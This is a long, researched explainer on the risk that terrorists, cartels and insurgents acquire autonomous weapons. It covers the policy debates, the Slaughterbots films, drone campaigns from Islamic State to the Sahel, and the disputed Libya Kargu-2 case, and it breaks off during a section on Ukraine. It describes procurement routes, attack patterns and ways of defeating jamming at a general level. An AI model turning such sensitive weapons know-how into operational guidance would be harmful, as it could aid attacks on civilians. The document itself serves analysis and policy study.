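# Proliferation of autonomous weapons to terrorists and other non-state actors

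## What do people fear will happen if terrorists get autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS), and campaigners call it a killer robot. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and since 2017 in the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Most of the discussion is about whether an army's machines can tell soldiers from civilians and who is responsible when they can't. Less of it is about who else might get the weapons. Terrorists, insurgents and cartels already attack with drones that people steer. Diplomats, campaigners and AI researchers have warned for more than a decade that these groups will go on to use drones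 that choose their own targets, and that a few people could then kill on a scale that used to take an army.

### How much a person still decides

People use the word "drone" for machines with very different amounts of human control.

| Level of control | Who picks the target | What steers the last stretch | What each drone ties up during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | A pilot, in flight | The pilot | One pilot and a working link |
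| Flown to set coordinates | A person, before launch | Navigation software | Nobody, but the target must stay put |
| Terminal guidance | A pilot, in flight | Software that holds on to the pilot's choice | One pilot, until the hand-over |
| Own choice of target | Software, after launch | Software | Nobody |

A drone is an autonomous weapon only if it chooses its own target. The small "first-person view" (FPV) drones used in the war in Ukraine are mostly remotely piloted, though some have terminal guidance added. The pilot steers using the drone's camera and often flies the drone straight into the target. Long-range one-way attack drones such as Iran's Shahed fly to preset coordinates.

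Stuart Russell (2022), a Berkeley computer scientist who became the best-known scientific advocate of banning autonomous weapons, explains autonomy by comparison with a chess program. A person writes the code and starts the program, but the program picks the moves, in positions nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera detects after launch, which its user could not have known. A drone flown to set coordinates is not autonomous by this test, however sophisticated its navigation, because a person chose the coordinates.

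In practice, it is hard to separate autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that militaries are automating one task after another, much as carmakers added lane keeping and then self-parking. Philip Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, calls Israel's Harpy and Harop "semi-autonomous", yet describes them as circling an area, searching for targets and attacking what they find. Taken literally, that description fits a weapon that chooses its own targets.

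### Who could get them, and by what route

A non-state actor is any armed group or person outside a recognised government, so the term covers people with little in common. An insurgency that holds a city can run workshops, a cartel has the money to hire people, and a lone attacker has only a garage and what can be ordered by post. State-backed groups differ from all of these because a government gives them weapons, parts or training.

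An armed group could get an autonomous weapon in three ways. In a transfer, a sponsor supplies it. For example, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has flown Iranian-made military drones since 2004, according to Chertoff. In a diversion, the group steals the weapon, captures it, or buys it after it has leaked from an army's stocks. In self-building, the group assembles it from civilian products.

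Analysts disagree about which route to autonomous weapons matters most. *Assess Autonomous Weapons* (2024), a policy paper, divides the weapons into homemade ones, off-the-shelf military products and specialist "boutique" systems, and says that non-state actors who see a benefit in a minimal homemade version can already build one. Chertoff doubts that. He argues that a group needs not only explicit knowledge, such as blueprints and code, but also tacit knowledge, the feel for a technology that comes only from working with it. He therefore worries more about weapons that groups acquire ready-made. Felix Choussat (2026), a researcher at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, adds that states may come to see cheap, indiscriminate drones as a way to equip terrorist proxies.

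### Who raised the alarm

Campaigners were the first to voice fears about autonomous weapons, and terrorists were not their main worry. When Human Rights Watch wrote to Russell in February 2013 to enlist him, it raised the possibility of robots shooting children who were playing with toy guns, and of machines lacking the compassion that can restrain a soldier. Its coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched that April. Campaigners also had a legal objection, the "accountability gap". As Opinio Juris' *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024) puts it, nobody can hold a machine liable. In April 2025, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, considered policing as well as war. It argued that autonomous weapons would violate the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principles of dignity and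 non-discrimination.

All of these objections would apply even if terrorists never obtained autonomous weapons. Some hardly apply to terrorists, such as the objection that machines remove compassion from decisions to kill, because a group that sets out to kill civilians already lacks that compassion.

Warnings about terrorists using autonomous weapons came mostly from security analysts and AI researchers. Chertoff reports that Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told the CCW's expert meeting in April 2015 that these weapons would be valuable to non-state actors and could be used for indiscriminate violence and terrorist acts. That July, 4,667 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban and predicting that an arms race between major powers would end with the weapons on the black market. In August 2017, Elon Musk and other founders of AI and robotics companies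 wrote to the CCW about "weapons that despots and terrorists use against innocent populations".

Diplomats said little about this fear, though under the CCW's 2019 Guiding Principles states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring such weapons. Germany told the GGE in April 2018 that autonomous weapons could "exacerbate the threat of terrorism", but Chertoff found only "a few throwaway lines" on the matter otherwise at that session. He thought this neglect was perverse, because a professional army will hold back a weapon it cannot predict, while a terrorist group has less reason to care if the weapon hits the wrong people. His point about motive is sound, but it does not show that such a group could build or obtain one.

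Russell came to think the campaign's early focus on accidental killing was a strategic mistake. He writes that both sides were arguing over how accurately a machine picks targets, when the bigger question was how many machines someone could send.

### The argument from scale

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argues that the costly part of an autonomous weapon is its software, which can be copied for almost nothing. Once someone has written the algorithms that coordinate a swarm, he argues, others can readily share them and load them into their own drones. This applies to publicly available code, but Chertoff points out that a military weapon's code spreads only if its makers share it or someone captures the weapon and reverse-engineers it.

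Those who fear this also argue that civilian parts are enough to build autonomous weapons. *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, an article in The Conversation by supporters of a ban, described swarms of armed quadcopters as technology "practically on the shelves of hardware stores". Choussat cites the sanctions on Russia, which failed to cut its arms makers off from ordinary electronics. Russell adds that a weapon can be much less reliable than a civilian product, since a self-driving car must not make mistakes but a weapon that works four times in five is good enough for an army. By contrast, Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, judged such weapons too expensive, and people with the skills too scarce, for most states, let alone armed groups. She was writing while the weapons were still in development, and she did not expect these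 barriers to last.

The last step is the most important because autonomy removes the need for one pilot per drone. Ten pilots can fly ten drones at a time. To fly a hundred, they must recruit, train and trust ninety more people, any of whom may talk to the police. If the drones choose their own targets, the same ten people are limited by how many drones they can build or buy, arm, hide and move into place, rather than by the number of pilots.

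Those limits are considerable, and autonomy does little to reduce them. A drone flown to set coordinates also needs no pilot, so a group with a hundred of them can already launch them all at a fuel depot. Autonomy adds the ability to attack targets that move, or whose position nobody knew at launch, which in practice means vehicles and people. This is why the fears centre on massacre and assassination more than on damage to buildings.

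In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn uses Intel's light shows to illustrate the growth in the number of drones flown together. Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. The shows demonstrate how few people it takes to run a large fleet. But the drones follow set paths through empty sky and don't have to identify targets, so they are weak evidence that a fleet could do that harder task.

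### The Slaughterbots films

After two years of giving presentations, Russell decided that slides would not persuade people. He told Lucien Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that he wrote a one-page outline for a short film, and that the production company kept little of it when rewriting. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the film.

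*Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes, premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. In it, the head of an arms company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a person and kills him. He says a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones on members of the US Congress and on student activists in several countries. Russell appears at the end to say that the film only combines technologies that already exist. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. At the CCW, the Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

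A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out in November 2021 and showed more fictional attacks on civilians. This time the filmmakers asked the UN to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Scharre, by then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, responded within weeks with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He called the film good propaganda but a miserable argument. In a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he wrote that it rests on four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable,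 at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018, with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". They said history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would not work, and called it "wishful thinking" to hope that an unregulated arms race would make people safer.

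The reply's argument about mass production does not depend on governments wanting a weapon of mass destruction. Russell thinks autonomous weapons automatically become one because a user can launch as many as he likes. Three years after the film, a commenter on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* objected that nobody was publicly developing such drones. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have mass-produced small attack drones, at about $500 each by Choussat's figure. But they built them to hit soldiers and vehicles, and people still pilot most of them. Choussat grants that most countries have no motive to make drones for indiscriminate killing. Scharre therefore underestimated the scale of production, but he has so far been right about its purpose.

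Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that "something as simple as chicken wire" would stop the drones in the film. The war in Ukraine has since tested such defences extensively, and nets now hang over miles of Ukrainian road. Choussat says three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets, but still thinks the defences will fail. Jamming, the most useful defence, cuts the link between drone and pilot, but an autonomous drone has no such link. Nets and interceptors can protect a base or a road, but hardly a whole city. In The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares*, an expert named Shaikh expects drones and defences to keep overtaking each other, with neither gaining a lasting advantage. However, the evidence that defences work comes from armies that are ready for an attack every day, unlike people on a shopping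 street.

The two sides agreed more about terrorist access than their titles suggest. Scharre trusted governments to guard military-grade weapons, but he also wrote that the means of turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons were "already too ubiquitous to stop", and that no ban would change that. Russell later disputed his view of bans, pointing to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which he thinks have worked partly because their moral message is so simple. That record is a mixed guide to what terrorists will do. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo made sarin and released it in the 1990s, decades after states had outlawed gas in war.

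The remaining fear is of large coordinated attacks. In his closing piece in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) partly conceded this point. Armed groups had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones, and he predicted more such attacks, with larger numbers and greater autonomy, and eventually true swarms. He still thought non-state actors were unlikely to reach a scale that deserved to be called mass destruction. On the CNAS (2018) website, he wrote that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about politics and how institutions react to a new technology.

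### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force, makes the fullest case for that label. Kallenborn defines a swarm as drones that adjust their behaviour in response to messages from one another. Many drones that people fly separately, or along pre-programmed paths, are only "drones en masse". He applies the label only to armed swarms that can move by themselves and pick their own targets.

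Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, identifies three things that have led people to set nuclear, biological and chemical weapons apart from others: the amount of harm they do, the moral objection that they cannot spare civilians, and the unusual way they kill, such as by disease or radiation. He argues that drone swarms meet the first criterion because a user can add drones until the swarm crosses any threshold of harm, and he proposes 1,000 drones with a small charge each as a rough benchmark. He argues that they meet the second because software cannot reliably tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle, and because one drone's mistake can spread through the swarm. They do not meet the third, since they carry ordinary explosives.

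Classifying autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction could bring them under two treaties, which ban such weapons from the seabed and from outer space without defining them. It could also affect public support for military action. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 percent of Americans favoured military intervention in Syria, but 63 percent favoured it if the government used chemical weapons on its people.

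Critics of the term "weapon of mass destruction" say it is vague and wrongly equates chemical shells with hydrogen bombs. They argue that this confusion helped build support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The US government alone has used about twenty definitions. Kallenborn replies that the alternatives only list types of weapons and give no guidance on how to treat a new one. The UN's 1946 definition at least covers future weapons of "comparable" destructive effect.

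Another objection to the test of harm is that almost any weapon, even a rifle, causes mass destruction in large enough numbers. Supporters of the label have to answer that a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them, so their case is only as strong as the argument from scale.

Kallenborn condemns swarms because they cannot discriminate, whereas Russell fears that a swarm could pick out and kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60, or every member of one religious group. Scharre remarked early on that the weapons in the film were "actually fairly discriminate". Both fears may be reasonable, but for different machines, and better recognition software weakens Kallenborn's moral objection while adding to Russell's worry. Choussat wrote in July 2026 that only people could yet tell a camouflaged friend from an enemy on the battlefield, but that an attacker who means to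 kill whoever is there doesn't need that skill.

The label is harder to defend for terrorists. One reader, commenting on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took some comfort that trucks and rifles have been available for decades, so the world already knows roughly how often terrorists use such things and how well. Kallenborn knew of no non-state actor that had developed a true swarm by 2020. He expected such groups to find it especially hard to make drones communicate and adapt to one another, though they could already fly many ordinary drones at once.

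## How have terrorists, insurgents and criminals used armed drones so far?

Armed groups sought uncrewed aircraft long before consumer drones went on sale. In the early 1990s Aum Shinrikyo bought two remote-controlled helicopters to spray sarin, but crashed both in tests. When its members attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, they carried the sarin onto the trains themselves. Hezbollah had more success with Iranian drones. It flew one with a camera over northern Israel in November 2004 and launched several more in the 2006 war. Some of those carried explosives, but none is known to have hit a target.

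*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, lists other groups that had acquired drones or tried to, including al-Qaeda, the Afghan Taliban and Colombia's FARC guerrillas. By late 2016 there had been incidents or plots in 13 countries and territories. Most groups achieved little with drones before the Islamic State, which controlled cities and workshops and had a steady supply of shop-bought quadcopters.

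### Islamic State in Iraq and Syria

Iraqi authorities found toy planes in June 2013 when they raided three workshops for making chemical agents. Rassler calls this the first publicised discovery of an Islamic State drone. By 2015 the group's pilots were filling in flight forms with tick boxes for the type of mission, including "bombing". The first deaths came in October 2016, when explosives hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it.

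In January 2017 the group released a video of its quadcopters dropping small munitions on soldiers and vehicles. *A Decade of Jihadi Organizations' Use of Drones*, by MEMRI, an institute that monitors jihadist media, describes almost daily attacks after that. Rassler estimates that the attacks peaked in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, at between 60 and more than 100 bombings a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, said that 70 drones flew in one 24-hour period, with 12 overhead at one point. Separate pilots probably flew these drones from a distance, so they were not a swarm in Kallenborn's sense. Rassler found no case of the group using autonomous or even pre-programmed drones.

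The group bought most of what it needed on the open market. Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, ran technology companies in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain and used them as fronts. Between October 2014 and August 2015 they ordered from at least nine companies in the United States and Canada. The purchases appear to have been legal, although the brothers often used false names. Some of the goods went straight to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town that Islamic State controlled. On one day in March 2015 Sujan placed the same order with one company 12 times, spending more than $16,000.

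Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about this first round of buying, thinks the group wanted the equipment for a project to counter American drones, so it probably had little to do with bombing. An airstrike killed Sujan in December 2015, and Sobuj turned to buying complete drones from Spain until police arrested him in September 2017.

Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones, used serial numbers to trace nine drones recovered in the field back to seven retailers in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. One drone, bought through an Indian website in August 2016, was activated in Britain that November and turned up in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon after. None of the seven retailers had sold to the brothers, so the group may well have had several networks, and closing one did not cut off supply. The organisation's fuller study, *Red Flags and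 Choke Points* (2020), covers the group's improvised weapons in general. According to AFP's *IS built up arsenal after 'red flags' ignored* (2020), the study found that governments and suppliers had missed warning signs and that much of the material had moved through southern Turkey.

The attacks killed few people for all this effort. Military officials believed that the bombs had killed more than a dozen people and wounded dozens. The number of wounded looks low, because a surgeon in Mosul estimated in February 2017 that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten drone casualties a day, which would pass a hundred within two weeks. Neither figure is a proper count. The group also used drones to guide suicide car bombers and correct mortar fire, and nobody has counted the resulting deaths separately. Residents said they checked the sky every time they left the house.

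The campaign collapsed within months, and observers reported only seven drone sightings in September 2017. Over the summer, US aircraft had bombed depots, workshops and pilot schools and killed eight commanders who obtained or armed the drones. The coalition had also brought in jammers, the manufacturer DJI had blocked flights over much of the region, and the group had lost Mosul in July. These events overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but Rassler treats territory as critical to the group's rise. Factories, captured explosives and a central bureaucracy had allowed it to turn a hobbyist's technique into regular production, and a group in hiding has none of these. The group had been spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, while the Pentagon's programme to stop such drones cost $700 million.

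### Caracas and the use of drones for assassination

On 4 August 2018, two explosions interrupted a speech by Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, at a military parade in Caracas. His government said that attackers had tried to kill him with two commercial drones, each carrying about a kilogram of explosive. Maduro was unhurt, and the government reported seven injured soldiers.

At first, people disputed whether drones had been used. Firefighters at the scene told reporters that a gas tank had blown up in a nearby flat, but bystanders' videos then showed a drone in flight and an explosion, which made that explanation hard to defend. It is still unclear who was behind the attack. A little-known group of dissident soldiers claimed responsibility, while Maduro blamed Colombia's outgoing president, who denied it. Maduro also used the attack to justify arresting opponents, some of whom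 suspected that he had staged it. In 2019 a man who said he had helped to organise the attack told CNN that the plotters had bought the drones online in the United States and practised in Colombia.

The Venezuelan government said that jamming threw one drone off course and that the other hit an apartment block. If so, the first drone failed because it relied on a radio link, and one that steered itself might have reached Maduro. But the government had an interest in looking well defended, and bad flying would also explain why the drones missed.

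Later attempts had mixed results. In January 2019 a Houthi drone exploded over a parade at al-Anad air base in Yemen and killed at least six people, including a head of military intelligence. In November 2021 drones carrying explosives struck the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi, wounding several guards but not him. These attacks show that a drone can reach a guarded person at an announced place and time. But a person must still guide the drone there or know the place in advance, and an attacker who knows the place can also use a rifle or a car bomb.

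### Groups with a government behind them

The Houthis, who control northwestern Yemen, have much more capable drones than most other non-state groups. In January 2018 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen reported that the Houthis' Qasef-1 attack drone was virtually identical to an Iranian model. A year later it described a newer Houthi drone with a range of up to 1,500 kilometres. The Panel found that the group assembled aircraft in Yemen using components from abroad, many of them commercial, which makes it hard to classify the drones as either transferred or self-built. Iran supplied a proven design and the training to go with it.

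The Houthis probably did not carry out the most damaging attack they have claimed, in which drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in September 2019 and briefly halved the country's oil output. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen concluded that the Houthis had not launched the weapons, partly because they came from the north. Attacks claimed by state-backed groups are generally hard to attribute, since a sponsor can carry out an attack and let the group take the credit. A Houthi missile and drone attack killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022, and a single Houthi drone killed one person in Tel Aviv in July 2024.

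From November 2023 the Houthis also attacked more than 100 merchant ships in and around the Red Sea, and had sunk four by July 2025. Missiles and explosive boats did most of the damage to those four. The aerial drones mattered mainly because they were numerous and cheap. Navies fired costly missiles to stop them, and shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa.

Hamas also receives help from Iran, but its most useful drones on 7 October 2023 were small commercial ones. Hamas pilots used them to drop explosives on the watchtowers, communications masts and remote-controlled guns along the Gaza border, so the Israeli army lost part of its view of the border as the assault began. The drones were used for only minutes, but the attack would have been much harder without them. Gunmen then killed most of the roughly 1,200 people who died.

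Hezbollah used its larger one-way attack drones alongside rockets in the war that followed. On 13 October 2024 one hit the dining hall of an army training base near Binyamina, killing four soldiers and wounding about 60 people. Six days later another struck Benjamin Netanyahu's private house in Caesarea while he was away. The Binyamina strike killed perhaps a third as many people as officials attributed to Islamic State's whole bombing campaign. A single drone was enough because military drones carry far more than modified quadcopters.

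### Mexican cartels and other criminal groups

In October 2017, about a year after Islamic State's first drone killing, police in the Mexican state of Guanajuato arrested four men with a rifle and a drone rigged to drop a bomb. Mexico's defence secretary acknowledged drone attacks on police and soldiers in April 2021, according to KEDT (2026). In August 2024, the army admitted for the first time that cartel drones had killed some of its soldiers.

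Counts of drone attacks attributed to Mexican cartels vary widely. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026) summarises a study by NCITE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha. Its researchers found 221 incidents between 2021 and 2025, of which 27 were fatal, with 77 people killed. They could not identify the group responsible for 136 of the incidents. They attributed 42 to the Jalisco New Generation Cartel and 28 to La Nueva Familia Michoacana, and more than half of La Nueva Familia Michoacana's attacks happened within three days in March 2024. Semanario ZETA's *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026), which draws on defence ministry records as well as independent monitors, reports more than 1,000 bombings from the air since 2020. The ministry's records probably include many attacks that soldiers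 reported but newspapers did not. ZETA also wrongly describes all 221 of the NCITE incidents as lethal, when only 27 were.

Mexican cartels' drone attacks have spread well beyond the mountain villages of Michoacán and Guerrero. Zarate's *Cárteles mexicanos usan drones para lanzar explosivos y transportar drogas* (2026) reports them in 17 states. In October 2026, troops in Sinaloa seized 48 drones, along with landmines and homemade bombs, in one operation (The Rio Times, *Mexico Seizes 48 Drones in Sinaloa Cartel Heartland*, 2026).

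Cartels use armed drones mostly against civilians, village defence forces and rivals, and less often against the police and army, though NCITE's researchers think this is changing. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drones as Tools of Coercion* (2026) describes a study by Håvard Haugstvedt of 44 incidents from 2017 to 2024. Haugstvedt compares the cartels' practice to a miniature strategic bombing campaign. On this reading, cartels use drones to frighten people into leaving or paying, so a low death toll does not mean the attacks have failed.

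Other criminals in the region have quickly taken up armed drones. Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* cites about 670 armed-drone events recorded since 2018 by Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a conflict monitor. More than 72 percent of them occurred between January 2025 and August 2026. That is roughly 24 a month across the region's gangs, cartels and guerrillas, well below the rate of Islamic State alone in spring 2017. In October 2025, a bomb fell on security forces in Rio de Janeiro during a raid by some 2,500 police and soldiers (Amaya, 2026, *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*).

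### The spread of FPV drones from Ukraine

The mass use of FPV drones in Ukraine from 2023 gave armed groups elsewhere a new example to copy. The best-documented case is in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters investigation, traces the drone attacks there back to September 2023, when JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali and neither exploded. By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 drone attacks by JNIM, and 235 across four countries when attacks by Mali's Tuareg-led separatists, the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), are included.

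Much of that growth seems to be recent. ADF Magazine reported nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in all of Africa in 2025, almost triple the year before. If the two counts use similar methods, well over half of the 235 took place in 2026. JNIM still mostly drops bombs, but analysts told Reuters that it stepped up its use of drones that crash into their targets this year. *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026) reports that JNIM opened an ambush near Niono with drones on 28 September 2026, followed by a ground attack, and that at least four Russians died.

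The separatists' spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians looking for ways to hurt the Russian forces in Mali gave them a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. The separatists first used attack drones about ten months later, in July 2024. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the Sahel. Reuters could not establish whether the separatists passed any of the training on to JNIM, although the two fought together in April 2026.

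Islamic State's African branches have been slower to adopt armed drones. Its West Africa Province has used attack drones 15 times since 2024, including in four simultaneous assaults on Nigerian forces in October 2025 that Solano (2026) describes in *Drone Terror Rising*. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, M23 rebels struck Kisangani airport with drones in February 2026, according to NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions.

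Drone attacks in Colombia rose sharply between 2023 and 2025. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives ACLED's figures as 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry's figures for the same years are 0, 61 and 333. The gap is another reason not to treat any one count as the total.

In Myanmar, the groups fighting the military government largely taught themselves to use armed drones. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Bata and Figueiredo (2026) attribute the drones' rapid spread to commercial components, freely available knowledge and informal networks through which groups share what they learn. In April 2024 the resistance sent about 30 drones towards the capital, Naypyidaw. The junta reported no casualties.

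Sudan has by far the highest death toll, but it is also by far the weakest example of improvised weapons. Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025, a sevenfold increase on 2024, according to ACLED figures in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That total includes strikes by both the army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF). ACLED says that networks linked to the United Arab Emirates supply the RSF, while the army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt. The Emirates deny arming the RSF.

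### How fast the methods spread

ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in attacks at least once in the five years to 2025, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. More than 90 percent of non-state drone attacks were in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

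Rassler (2025) describes terrorist drone use as long stable periods broken by bursts of rapid innovation, and the cases fit that pattern. Islamic State's bomb-dropping drones came two decades after Aum Shinrikyo's remote-controlled helicopters, but others copied the drones within months, beginning with the Iraqi forces fighting Islamic State. The second burst came from the war in Ukraine.

Much of the knowledge spread in person. UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African affiliates, and ADF Magazine says that the Houthis are working with both al-Shabaab and Islamic State's branch in Somalia. This supports Chertoff's point that groups need practical experience as well as instructions. But that need is less reassuring than he found it, because a month's course and a few instructors seem to be enough for piloted drones, and Myanmar's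 fighters managed with less.

The number of drones in a single attack has grown much more slowly than the number of groups using them. Islamic State had 12 in the air at once in 2017, the attackers of the Russian base in Syria used 13 in 2018, and Myanmar's resistance sent about 30 in 2024. No group that builds or modifies its own drones has yet come close to Kallenborn's benchmark of 1,000.

### Drones beside guns and bombs

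In Mexico, about one in eight recorded drone attacks killed anyone. Drone attacks there killed 77 people over five years, while HSToday's *Mexico's Escalating Cartel Violence and Expanding Cross-Border Threats* reports more than 1,500 cartel-related murders in January 2026 alone. Gunmen killed 11 people that month in one attack on a football field in Guanajuato. In Africa, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies linked a record 23,872 deaths in a year to militant Islamist groups, according to allAfrica's *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa Amid Shifting Tactics* (2026). Nobody has published the share killed by drones, but a few hundred drone attacks over three years can't account for much of that total unless they were far deadlier than those in Mexico.

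Dass (2026), in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism*, finds that lone attackers and small cells increasingly try to use drones. Small drones carry only small bombs, but Dass expects this limit to matter less than the fear they cause. Their military value is clearer in the Sahel, where a drone costing a few hundred dollars now threatens aircraft, fuel depots and bases, and governments have lost the control of the air they once assumed they had.

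### Who chose the targets

As far as public evidence shows, a person chose the target in each of these campaigns. Pilots flew the drones used by Islamic State, the cartels and the Sahel's insurgents. The Houthis and Hezbollah sent their long-range drones mostly to locations that someone had chosen before launch. Reuters describes a quadcopter in Mali that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but it also says remote pilots fly FPV drones, and it does not indicate that software chose the target.

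The Jalisco cartel has experimented with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which a jammer cannot block. Jamming is the most common defence against drones and ought to push groups towards autonomy, but the cable lets a pilot keep control, so a group can overcome jamming without software that picks targets.

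## How close are such groups to weapons that choose their own targets?

### The disputed case in Libya

Many articles date the first autonomous attack on people to Libya in 2020. They rely on two paragraphs by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo on the country. In spring 2020, forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government drove the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, away from Tripoli. The Panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating men. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by machine vision. According to the Panel, the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

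The passage does not establish whether any weapon chose its own target. The word "or" means that ordinary remotely piloted aircraft may have made some or all of the attacks, and "remotely engaged" suggests that a person was controlling the weapons. A drone that can attack without a link to an operator may still have had one that day. The Panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone.

Much of the press went further. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened with an attack on soldiers by a drone that selects its own targets, and said the UN experts implied that some soldiers had died, though it added "if confirmed". Connecticut Public (2021) announced the weapon's "wartime debut" before noting that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook,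 reprints a more sceptical article from The Verge. Even that article says Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drones, but in the Panel's text those words refer to his Pantsir air-defence systems, not his soldiers.

According to UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, Kallenborn and the journalist David Hambling were the first to report the passage. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that software picked the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could be used that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle. McDonald's reading fits the text better. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported that the manufacturer, STM, rejected the story.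 STM's own marketing, however, had described on-board machine learning for use against vehicles and people. But after a military exercise in 2026, STM (2026) itself claimed the "fully autonomous destruction of targets" by 20 Kargu drones and called it a world first.

How the Kargu-2 reached Libya matters more to the question of who gets such weapons than what it did there. The Panel listed the transfer among Turkey's violations of the arms embargo. The recipients fought for a recognised government, so they don't count as a non-state actor, but a sponsor that will break an embargo to arm a government could do the same for a rebel group.

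### Two cases from the war in Ukraine

The next claim at least has a named source. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had tested ten autonomous quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, in mid-2024. The drones searched for targets and attacked them with no link to any operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises the interview. Nobody watched the attack, but pilots flew other drones over the area afterwards and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

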